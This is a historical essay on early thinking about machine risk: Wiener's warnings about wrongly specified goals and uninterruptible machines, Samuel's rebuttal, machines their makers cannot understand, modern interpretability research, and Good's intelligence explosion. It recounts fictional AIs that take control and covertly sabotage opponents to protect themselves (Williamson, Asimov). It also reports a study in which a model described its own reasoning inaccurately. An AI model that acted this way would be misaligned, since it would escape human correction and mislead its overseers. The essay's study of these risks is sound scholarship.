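Wiener thought a fast machine could do harm because people may give it the wrong goal. He considered it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write rules for scoring them. If the rules left out something that the country cared about, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including the country's survival.

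In Wiener's more everyday example, an owner programs an automatic bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts him. Only then does he learn that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example involves neither intelligence nor great speed, but it works only if the owner sees no results until the end, since a visit to his warehouse would save him. Wiener later made this condition explicit. He wrote that people usually get what they want by comparing each stage with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. When a machine does the comparing, and nobody can inspect it before it reaches its goal, a badly chosen goal goes uncorrected. He said he would hate to ride in the first car to steer itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over.

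Wiener then turned to stories about magic. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy orders a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the spell that stops it and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from his son's factory reports that machinery has killed the young man, and hands over £200 in sympathy. The father had not said that he wanted the money only if his son lived. Wiener concluded in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had "better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want.

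Wiener's third story, from the *Arabian Nights*, fits his argument badly. A fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a genie who has vowed to kill whoever lets him out. The fisherman survives by daring the genie to show that he can fit back into the jar. Wiener listed the story among tales of literal-minded magic, but this genie acts from a grudge, not a misread instruction, and the rest of Wiener's argument doesn't rely on a hostile will.

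By this time science fiction writers had imagined machines that carry out orders as literally as magic grants wishes. In Isaac Asimov's *Little Lost Robot*, published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1947, an irritated man tells a robot to go and lose itself, and it hides among dozens of identical robots. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in the same magazine that July, an inventor named Sledge, horrified by war, has built humanoid machines with a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They follow it by taking over all work, forbidding any activity that carries a risk, and operating on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Sledge tries to destroy the central machine that controls them but fails, and they operate on him too.

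In the story itself, Sledge explains what he wanted from the directive and is appalled by how literally the machines obey it. Williamson published the idea of machines that obey too literally before any of Wiener's warnings, and in a more frightening form, because his directive sounds kind. A general who scores a war game on points has obviously left something out, but it is much harder to say what is missing from an order to keep people safe.

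Williamson and Wiener differed on how control fails. Williamson's characters see exactly what is wrong but cannot stop the machines, which are stronger and more watchful than they are. The machine's owner in Wiener's article could easily stop it but doesn't know that he should. Wiener's 1960 article does not mention Williamson, so it doesn't show that the idea passed from one to the other. By 1962 the theme was common enough in computer stories for Ascher to give "literal fulfilment" its own heading.

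### The warning before 1960

Wiener had been working on the argument for more than ten years. In 1949 The New York Times asked him for an essay on what a fully developed machine age would be like, but never ran it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows that he had already used *The Monkey's Paw* in the typescript. He predicted that machines would do what people ask, and "not what we ought to ask them to do". In an excerpt that Vice published about six decades later, he wrote that if people made machines that learn, every bit of independence they gave them would be "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

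In the next few years Wiener was calmer about machines acting on their own. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper Le Monde in December 1948 and imagined a machine that would govern a state by predicting how people behave. Wiener discussed this prospect at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. In the 1954 edition he concluded that such a machine was far too crude to gain control over humanity by itself, and that the real danger was that some people would use it to control the rest. He considered Butler's statements more "incisive figures of speech" than science. In a 1952 paper he described the dangers of machines as "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

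The 1960 article seems to differ from these texts because learning machines had advanced. In 1949 Wiener wrote about them as a possibility. In the 1954 edition he judged that the time was "not yet ripe" for a chess machine that learned. Samuel published his results with checkers in July 1959, and Wiener gave his lecture in Chicago five months later. Wiener did not say that Samuel's program had changed his mind, but the dates fit, and the program is the main evidence in his article.

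### Samuel's refutation

Samuel was therefore well placed to object. He replied in Science on 16 September 1960, adding "A Refutation" to Wiener's title. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of his reply. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's using rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

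Samuel denied Wiener's thesis that machines transcend the limits of their designers. Whether he was right depends on what "put in" means. If it means that everything a program does follows from its instructions and data, he was right, even about learning programs. But even in this sense, the programmer was not the only person who put things in, because some of the data came from games against other people. Wiener noted that a learning machine takes part of its playing personality from its opponents.

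In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that Samuel's own program is a counterexample if "put in" means that the programmer foresaw what would come out. A designer who had foreseen all the machine's new habits "should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation", but Samuel had lost to his program rather consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was no checkers expert and had beaten the program again after some instruction and practice. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in Fortune magazine, reported instead that it "now consistently beats him". The accounts differ over who was ahead by 1964, but Wiener's argument depends only on the period when the program was winning.

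Wiener's argument about control depends on the second meaning. People can prevent a harmful result only if they see it coming, and knowing that it followed from their instructions doesn't help them. Samuel's term "subsidiary intentions" even describes the war-game disaster fairly well. The programmer intends the machine to score points. With no will of its own and no magic, the machine applies the programmer's rules and derives the subsidiary intention of sacrificing the country, which was in some sense already contained in what the programmer put in.

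Samuel's reply is more effective against other parts of Wiener's article. It is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, who had wills, and to the story of the fisherman's genie. Samuel also fairly objects to the word "transcend", which makes beating someone at checkers sound like an escape.

In Burck's October 1964 feature, Samuel explained why losing to his program did not trouble him. The program used no knowledge that was unavailable to people. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. Samuel meant this as reassurance, but he came close to conceding Wiener's premise about time, because people cannot check an analysis before the machine acts on it if checking would take them years.

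Samuel still expected that people would necessarily stay in charge. He predicted programs that would change their own rules, and even programs for designing more powerful machines, but insisted that people would first have to show the machines how to proceed. That would require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine would have. This argument fails for a learning machine. Samuel knew better than anyone how his program learned, but that did not make him understand checkers as well as the program came to play it.

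Samuel allowed one apparent exception, which was that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because researchers knew too little about how the brain's cells connect. He added that any progress would come from better understanding, which would also bring better control. But the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a machine, the Perceptron, that learned to recognise letters by strengthening its own connections. Like Alfred Marshall with his wheels and bands, he did not need to know in advance where the connections would end up. Samuel's reassurance rested on the assumption that people must understand a mind-like machine in order to build it, and the makers of today's chatbots have built very capable systems without that understanding.

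Burck took a version of Wiener's worry about speed more seriously than Samuel did. He cited a recent article in Science by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to decide. He answered that experts were already studying the problem, and that a business which left its judgement to machines would lose out to smarter competitors. The second point is somewhat reassuring about bottle factories, whose owners can go bankrupt and be replaced, but much less so about nuclear war.

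Samuel did not change his mind. In comments drafted in March 1981 on Wiener's 1952 paper, Samuel (1981) praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He wrote that Wiener's fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified", and that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. Two decades without a catastrophe are some evidence for this, but weaker than they look, because Wiener was warning about learning machines with the power to do irreversible things, and most computers in those decades ran fixed programs. The remark about human failings is hardly an objection, because Wiener agreed that the mistake in each of his examples was a human one. He was warning that a machine would carry out the mistake before anyone could correct it.

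### Fairy tales and engineering

Burck opened his feature with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines. He thought the fear of machines was as old as humanity and that these stories played on it. Wiener's argument drew partly on the older tales.

The argument about speed and information came from engineering. Feedback was the central subject of cybernetics, and the apprentice and his broom only illustrate what happens when feedback arrives too late. The argument about goals is more closely connected to the tales. Wiener was using them in 1949, when a learning machine that could beat its maker was still hypothetical. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he included the need for care with three wishes among the truths "we learned" from the fairy tales of childhood. This is fairly good evidence that he met the lesson in stories before he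 applied it to machines. But he also applied it because he expected trouble whenever two very different agents work towards a common purpose and one has only an incomplete account of what the other wants. Neither that reason nor his examples of the war game and the bottle factory depend on magic.

Contemporary science fiction is a much less likely source. *N. Wiener et W. Norbert* (Cassou-Noguès, 2013), a study of the short stories Wiener wrote under a transparent pseudonym, quotes his letters about it. Wiener had loved Jules Verne as a child and H. G. Wells as a young man, and he corresponded with Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but the recent growth of the genre "repelled" him. In one letter he said the old folklore of fairies and magic contained more relevant thought about the human problems of modern science. The three wishes and the magician's apprentice, he wrote, "gain nothing in poignancy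 by being dressed up in pseudo-scientific verbiage".

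## Machines built without being understood

Wiener noticed that the designers of a learning machine may lose track of how it reaches its conclusions, but Turing had written as much ten years earlier, and I. J. Good had already suggested calling such conclusions the machine's own judgements. Turing and Good thought that a machine its makers could not fully follow might be the most practical kind to build.

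People who say that nobody understands AI may mean one of three things. They may mean that builders can produce an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence, much as bakers raised bread for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive. They may mean that the makers of a learning machine cannot follow what it has learned, or that people depend on a machine whose workings everyone has forgotten. Each claim has its own history. The remedies also differ, because an old manual might help people who have forgotten how their machine works, but no manual exists for what a machine has taught itself.

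### Copying a brain without a theory of one

Good was the main statistician under Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biographical entry *Irving John (Jack) Good*. IBM hired him as a consultant for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. He lectured at the company's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed lecture, describes two ways to design an intelligent machine. Designers could analyse activities that need intelligence, such as chess or geometry, and write programs to carry them out, or they could imitate the physiology of the brain.

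Good argued that people might be able to imitate intelligence without first understanding what it is, because "it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it". He was replying to the seemingly obvious claim that understanding has to come first.

The perceptron was an attempt at something like this. A grid of sensory points, each either on or off, stands in for the eye. Random connections run from these points to a layer of association units, some exciting a unit and others inhibiting it. If a picture switches on *x* of a unit's excitatory points and *y* of its inhibitory ones, the unit's input is *x* − *y*. The unit multiplies this by its current "value", *v*, and sends the result to one of two response units. Of the two groups of association units, the one with the stronger signal tends to suppress the other.

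An experimenter trains the machine by choosing which response to reinforce, and reinforcement raises the values of the units that produced that response. Suppose one response means "square" and the other "circle", and a picture of a square gives them totals of 10 and 12, so the machine answers "circle". The experimenter reinforces "square" until its total for the same picture reaches 13, and the machine then answers correctly. After thousands of pictures, the values are the result of these corrections, and the experimenter has never had to define a square.

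Good pointed out that a square on such a grid can be defined exactly, and that an ordinary computer could apply the definition. Rosenblatt wanted his machine to sort pictures into classes without precise programming and "even without previous understanding on our part" of what the classes were. The random connections served the same purpose. Good argued that a large enough random network will already contain any smaller network the machine might need, so nobody has to design it. Randomness might "solve some problems of design by simply evading them".

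Good was not very impressed with the results so far. He had heard that Rosenblatt had withdrawn his mathematical theorems, the experiments had not been properly published, and it was only a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. He counted a well-chosen name and a lot of publicity among Rosenblatt's main contributions, and these had helped to bring in a grant of $100,000. The lecture therefore shows that the idea of building machines without understanding them was around in 1958, but not that anyone had made it work.

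Copying a brain also takes more knowledge than Good's remark suggests, because somebody who doesn't understand the brain has to guess which features matter. Good listed fifteen that a designer might need to imitate, from the vast number of neurons to the effects of drugs, and called the choice among them the "64-million dollar question". He guessed that useful machines would be hybrids, with an ordinary computer handling the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed and partly random networks handling the rest. He thought it more likely than not that someone would succeed within a hundred years and, if so, expected it to take between about 13 and 30 years.

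Good returned to the idea a few years later in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. On this view, most of the remaining progress depends on size and money and doesn't require a theory of what made Newton clever.

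Turing's "child machine" of 1950 came close to the same idea. A builder who teaches one machine, checks its progress and tries another doesn't need a theory of adult intelligence, although Turing never quite said so. Good traced the use of random starting structures back about twelve years, to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who devised a mathematical model of the neuron.

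In fiction, Isaac Asimov's *Liar!* (1941) has an earlier case of makers who don't understand what they have made. A factory produces a robot that can read minds. Its research director says this would be the most important advance in decades "if we knew how it happened", but assembling a robot brain takes 75,234 separate operations, and nobody can tell which of them went wrong. But the robot is an accident, and the company understands the ones it normally makes. Victor Frankenstein also builds a mind without a theory of minds, since he studies the causes of life and leaves the creature to learn language by itself. Shelley doesn't develop this point, however, so crediting her with the idea would mean reading it into the novel. Good's lecture contains the first known explicit statement of the general claim that people could set out to build intelligence without understanding it.

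### The teacher and the pupil

Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing wrote that he expected the teacher of a learning machine often to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if the pupil's behaviour remained partly predictable. He expected this to apply most strongly late in the machine's education. He contrasted it with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought this ignorance made it strange to say that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

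Turing also addressed the apparent paradox of how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules determine everything the machine will ever do. He answered that the rules that change are less ambitious ones with only temporary validity, and suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. The Constitution sets out how Congress makes laws and stays much the same while those laws change, so someone who knew only the Constitution would know little about the tax code.

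Earlier in the same paper, Turing mentioned a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. The program was a mystery only to other people, because Turing had written it and could have explained any of its replies, whereas the teacher of a learning machine can't explain its replies any better than anyone else can.

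An earlier form of the idea appears in a lecture Turing gave to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He imagined a machine that modified its own instructions until they had altered "out of all recognition" but still did useful work, making progress that nobody had foreseen when they set it up. People might fail to foresee such changes and still be able to understand them afterwards, so 1950 is the safer date for the claim that makers cannot follow what their machine has learned.

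Good took the next step in January 1958, in a talk to philosophers of science. He cited Turing's paper but complained that it disposed of objections without saying how to build anything. In the version published in the magazine Computers and Automation, *Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?* (1959), Good asked how a machine could form a degree of belief that its operators had not supplied. This is logically difficult because if the designers specify exactly how the machine is to reach its verdicts, it is applying their rules, and nobody would call that judging. The specification therefore has to be imprecise, but not so imprecise that the machine prints verdicts at random, because it would soon contradict itself.

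His solution was to train a partly random network with rewards and punishments. Designers might reward a correct verdict by bathing the machine in a chemical that made the artificial neurons it had just used fire more easily, and punish a wrong one with an antidote. They would scrap and redesign any machine that stayed "delinquent". If a machine behaved well and was very complicated, they could fairly say that it made its own judgements "because we should not know how they were made". In 1962 Good summarised the proposal as a point about language, saying that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

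This definition is peculiar because it depends on the observer as much as on the machine. If an engineer worked out the logic behind a decision, the decision would stop being a judgement, even though nothing in the machine had changed. But the definition does reflect how people talk, since people don't credit a pocket calculator with good judgement, however reliable it is.

This did not worry Good. He thought that because people would have brought the machine up, its judgements would tend to resemble theirs, and might equal their best ones while being much quicker. People come to trust a child or an apprentice in the same way, without being able to read their brains. This reasoning is less reassuring if the machine outgrows its teachers, as Good wanted it to. He wrote that if people wished it to develop a "mind of its own", they should at some stage let it learn directly from its own successes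 and failures instead of insisting that their judgements were better. The longer it learned this way, the less people could predict its conclusions from its upbringing.

### Computers designed by computers

Asimov published *The Evitable Conflict*, a story about people who cannot understand the machines they build, in the same year as Turing's paper. It is set in 2052, when four Machines run the world's economy and small things have begun to go wrong, such as a surplus of 20,000 tons of steel and a two-month delay to a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, who governs the world, asks the director of research at the company that built the Machines to have them checked. The director tells him that no human could do it, because a team of mathematicians spent years designing one artificial brain, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps. The robot psychologist Susan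 Calvin remarks that perhaps all roboticists should now die, "since we can no longer understand our own creations". Byerley has also asked one of the Machines about the steel, and it replied that the matter could not be explained.

Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to damage the careers of people in a movement that opposes them. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they must protect themselves. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it is wonderful. Readers can believe her because Asimov had given his robots a law against harming people. Without that law, neither Calvin nor Byerley could tell a benevolent plan from a bad one.

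Inventaire's catalogue entry for *The Evitable Conflict* places the story's first appearance in the June 1950 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, four months before Turing's paper came out in October. But Asimov revised the story for his collection *I, Robot*, which appeared that December. According to the fan-written site TV Tropes, the research director in the magazine version was still Peter Bogert, a character from the earlier stories, and Asimov brought in his younger successor for the book. Calvin's line about "our own creations" comes straight after her remarks on the new director and his dead predecessors, so Asimov may have written or altered it during the revision. The line may therefore not date from June 1950, though the plot about unreliable Machines presumably does.

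Asimov's explanation differs from Turing's. Humans cannot check his Machines because other machines designed them and because they handle too much data too quickly. Learning through training plays almost no part. In one scene, skill that people cannot put into words even limits what the Machines can do. Expert buyers can grade cotton by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle, but they cannot say how they do it, so nobody knows what information to give the Machine. The makers of a learning machine can get round this problem by showing it many tufts together with the buyers' verdicts.

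Asimov used the same device again in *The Feeling of Power* (1958), where computers have long designed their own successors, and Michael Crichton brought it to cinemas in *Westworld* (1973). Guests at an expensive holiday resort shoot, fight and sleep with lifelike robots. In a staff meeting, recorded in Scraps from the Loft's transcript *Westworld (1973)*, the chief supervisor compares a rising rate of breakdowns to an infectious disease, because they have spread from the resort's Roman section to the medieval one and now to the Western one. When a colleague doubts that machines can catch a disease, the supervisor answers that these are not ordinary machines. Other computers designed some of them, and "We don't know exactly how they work." After a mechanical rattlesnake bites a guest, the engineers take it apart and find neither damage nor any clue to the fault, but the staff keep the resort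 open.

*Westworld* came out eleven years before *The Terminator*, so cinema audiences could encounter the idea that engineers don't understand their own machines well before 1984. Storytellers and technical writers do not seem to have taken the idea from each other. Turing and Good explained opacity by learning, while the storytellers explained it by machines designing machines. Good did read some science fiction, and in his January 1958 talk he recalled a story in which androids differed from people only by a hidden stamp reading "made in Birmingham", but only to set androids aside as too speculative. The first known statement that makers cannot follow what a machine has learned appeared in technical writing, and the first about makers baffled by what their machines have designed probably appeared in fiction.

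### Knowledge that people have lost

The idea that people could forget how their machines work appeared much earlier in fiction. In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground in the care of a worldwide Machine, and every year people serve it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". As people get better at their own duties, they understand their neighbours' duties less. The "master brains" that built the Machine are dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and nobody understands "the monster as a whole".

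Forster shows step by step how this leads to disaster. Gasping sighs spoil the music and the bath water starts to smell. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises repairs, and then they get used to the defects. One night the beds fail to appear. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, people like its frankness, and a famous lecturer urges everyone to be patient. In the end the whole system stops and the people die. The Machine harms them without intending to, because it wears out like any other machine and nobody alive knows enough to repair it.

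Asimov's *The Feeling of Power* is a comedy on the same theme, but less hopeless. As Ascher summarised it in her survey of computer stories, computers have spread so widely that nobody knows how they work any more, and people can hardly believe that a human mind could do what a computer does. A technician who rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby studies how they work and learns to multiply with pencil and paper. The military sees a use for this, because a manned missile would be lighter and more expendable than one with a computer, and he kills himself. The technician could recover the knowledge because people had once put it into the machines. The knowledge in Good's trained network can't be recovered this way, because nobody ever had it.

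In *2066: Election Day*, another story in Ascher's survey, a computer picks the American president by testing the candidates for honesty, intelligence and love of peace. Only a few men know precisely how the computer works, and because they also know how to fool it, they choose the president. The public's trust in the machine gives these men their power. Wiener worried about this kind of abuse in the early 1950s.

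The best-known technical treatment came much later, from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was already famous for ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist and led some users to confide in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he devoted a chapter to "incomprehensible programs". He argued that many large systems had no theory behind them. Teams of programmers had built them up over years by adding patches, and most of the original programmers had left by the time an organisation came to rely on the result. No single person or small group could then explain the whole system, so people were afraid to change it, yet they could not do without it. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that people might understand their machines too late, and wrote that this had long since become reality.

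Wiener had warned about machines that learn, and Weizenbaum extended the warning to machines that don't. The person who wrote a rule in a program may have left years ago, and nobody may ever have understood how that rule would combine with ten thousand others. This weakens the reassurance that every rule in a programmed machine has an author who could in principle explain it. Still, a determined organisation could pay people to read the rules. Weizenbaum's book is strong evidence that the worry was respectable among computer scientists in the 1970s, but the first known statement of it is Forster's, 67 years earlier.

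### What training leaves behind

The systems behind today's chatbots fit two of the three claims well. A language model begins as a network of numbers set at random. A training program gives it a stretch of text, the network assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the program adjusts each number slightly to make the real next word more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of words, and further rounds of training then reward the kinds of answer the makers want. Engineers write the adjustment procedure, choose the network's size and layout, and select the text, but they do not write the method the finished model uses to add two numbers or find a rhyme. They didn't need a theory of language or arithmetic to obtain that method.

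Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Calvin's line in *I, Robot* is very similar, but her profession had once understood its robots and could "no longer" do so, while the lack of understanding Amodei describes has very little to do with forgetting.

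The makers can print out every one of the numbers, but the numbers don't correspond one by one to anything a person would recognise. Good described a version of this difficulty in 1958, when he compared the brain with Zatocoding, a system for indexing documents on punched cards. Each subject gets a random set of holes, and a document's card carries the holes for all its subjects. For a card with 40 positions and four subjects, his formula gives about six holes per subject as the best choice, which leaves roughly half the positions punched. A clerk learns almost nothing from a single hole, because it may serve many subjects, but can use all six holes for a subject to pull out the right cards with few mistakes. Good thought the brain probably reuses neurons in the same efficient way.

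Artificial networks do something similar, which researchers call superposition. In 2023 a team at Anthropic described a single unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, now often train a second network to separate such mixtures into "features", each of which tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

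The method can show how a model reached a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it was using the Texas features to reach its answer. The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the total and the other finding its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, however, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even for simple arithmetic.

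These methods missed a lot. The team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that features of this kind did worse than a much simpler statistical test at spotting harmful requests, and it gave work on them a lower priority. The simpler test can detect that something in the network goes along with a harmful request without explaining how the model uses it, so it is useful for flagging such requests but not much help in understanding how the model works.

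Showing that a network has no dangerous habits is harder than explaining one of its answers. By tracing an answer about Dallas, researchers learn how the network produced it on that occasion. To rule out a dangerous habit that appears only in rare circumstances, they would have to understand the parts of the network that their explanations leave out, or know in advance which circumstances to test.

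## Machines that design better machines

In *The Evitable Conflict*, Asimov explained that nobody understood the Machines because they came from a chain of artificial brains, each designing a better one. He didn't ask what would happen if the chain kept going. I. J. Good took up that question, and later writers on superintelligence quote his answer more than almost anything else from the period.

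In the full idea, a machine designs a machine better than itself, and the new machine then does the same. Most texts before Good contain only part of this.

### A calculator that mends its own faults

The earliest candidate is an 1847 remark about a crank-operated calculator. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* credits it to R. Thornton, editor of the American religious paper *The Expounder of Primitive Christianity*. As quoted there, Thornton fears that such machines would do schools "incalculable injury" and wonders whether better ones might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and grind out ideas beyond human understanding.

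The fuller text of the item shows that the paper was passing on a report by the editor of the Common School Advocate, who had seen a man demonstrating the machine on the way to Cincinnati. That editor raised the worry about schools, but the paper added the sentence about machines mending themselves, apparently as a joke at his expense. Thornton plausibly wrote it, since he edited the paper.

Joke or not, the remark describes a machine improving itself, sixteen years before Butler's letter. The machine comes up with the plan itself and ends up surpassing its makers. But nothing in the remark suggests that the mended machine would mend itself again, or do it faster. There is also no sign that Butler or anyone else in this history had read it.

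Writers after Darwin described machines improving over generations, but not machines designing better machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes a passage in which Alfred Marshall supposed that his learning machine "might make others like itself". The copies would vary slightly by accident, and those that found fuel most easily would last longest, so the machines would improve by natural selection. Butler wrote in *Erewhon* that people spend enormous labour on "making machines breed better and better", and that there seemed to be no limits to the accumulated improvements. Human engineers make the improvements in Butler's version, and in neither version does a cleverer machine speed them up.

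In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution*, published in the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1932, people and thinking machines live together contentedly until invaders arrive from space. One of the machines designs a successor made of pure energy, which defeats the invaders, but too late to save humanity. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the story beside Butler's warning about machines, but it fits loosely there because Campbell's machines are loyal and the invaders kill the humans. Fiction therefore had self-improving machines by 1932 without treating them as a threat. Campbell later edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, where *With Folded Hands* and *The Evitable Conflict* first appeared. He may have passed the idea on to their writers, but publication in his magazine is weak evidence that he did.

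### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann argued in a 1948 lecture, published in 1951, that machines above a certain minimum level of complication can reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". Below that level, he argued, complication is "probably degenerative", meaning that a machine which builds other machines can build only simpler ones. Everyday experience suggests that all machines have this limit, since a car factory, for example, is much more complicated than a car.

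His reasoning rested on a design for a machine with three parts. One builds whatever a coded description specifies, another copies descriptions, and the third controls the order of the work. When given a description of itself, the machine builds a second machine from it, copies the description and puts the copy inside the new machine, which can then do the same. Because the machine uses the description both as instructions to follow and as a text to copy, the description does not have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

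If someone adds the plan of an extra device to the description, the machine builds a copy of itself plus the device, so the new machine is more complicated than the one that built it. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann said that above a "critical size" the process could, if properly arranged, "become explosive", with each machine producing others "of higher potentialities than itself".

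A made-up example shows why a threshold matters so much. The first machine has an ability of 1 and takes one year to design the next.

- If each generation is 0.8 times as able as the last, ability falls to about 0.11 after ten generations.
- If each generation is 1.2 times as able as the last, ability rises to about 6.2 after ten generations.

Now suppose that a machine's design time is inversely proportional to its ability. Progress then speeds up if each machine is even slightly more able than the last, and slows down if each is slightly less able. In the 1.2 case, the second design takes ten months and the tenth takes about ten weeks. The total design time, 1 + 1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + …, approaches 6 but never passes it, so any number of generations, including the first, fits within six years. In the 0.8 case, the tenth design alone takes more than seven years.

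No real machine could complete endless generations in six years, because it would first hit some physical limit, such as the minimum time needed to build anything. The illustration also goes further than von Neumann did. He was talking about complication rather than intelligence, and he didn't say that each generation would arrive sooner than the last. Somebody also has to write the extra plan into the description, or an accident has to change the description, because his machine doesn't devise the improvement itself.

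*AI Risk & Opportunity* says that von Neumann "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which seems right. This is hard to reconcile with Dejan Grba's statement that von Neumann considered runaway AI and rejected it, at least if Grba meant the explosive process of the 1949 lectures. In the mid-1950s von Neumann also spoke to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". As Wikipedia quotes it, this remark is about technology in general, not machines that design machines.

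### Good's explosion

Good proposed that machines could design better machines. He later cited his 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree as his earliest reference to the idea. Hartree, a physicist, told BBC listeners that same year that computers work blindly and without thinking. A reader of Muehlhauser's timeline calls the review a hint, and the first full statement of the idea is in a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958.

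Once somebody has designed a good enough machine, he said, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine". He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

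Good said this in passing, near the end of a technical talk about artificial neurons. He did say he was "rather shaken", but by the idea of a different machine, a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County.

He also thought the change would be abrupt. No mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore especially valued attempts to imitate intelligence on ordinary computers, because such programs could be useful earlier, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is an early form of an argument that gradual progress is safer than sudden progress.

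Von Neumann used Good's terms "explosion" and "critical size" in his Illinois lectures of 1949, but Good may not have taken them from him. The lectures did not appear in print until 1966, and Good's own lecture cites von Neumann only on how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. Both men could have borrowed the terms from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction runs away above a critical size. Good may have heard about the lectures from somebody, but there is no testimony that he did.

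In his 1962 essay, Good added that once people had built a machine with the abilities of a baby Newton, they could educate it, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought medicine would advance dramatically from month to month, and human scientists might play only a minor role. He expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. They would need to offer political and economic advice to make up for the trouble. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations.

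The last and best-known version is Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that this machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

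This paper introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion", but the argument, including the danger and the need for the right aim, was already in the 1958 lecture. Several accounts still trace the idea to the paper, including *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's threat to human survival.

The argument works for one step. If people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is better at design than people are, it should be able to design something better than itself. But the definition does not establish how large the improvement would be, or whether the next one would be as large, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong.

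### His estimates

| Work | Good's estimate | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
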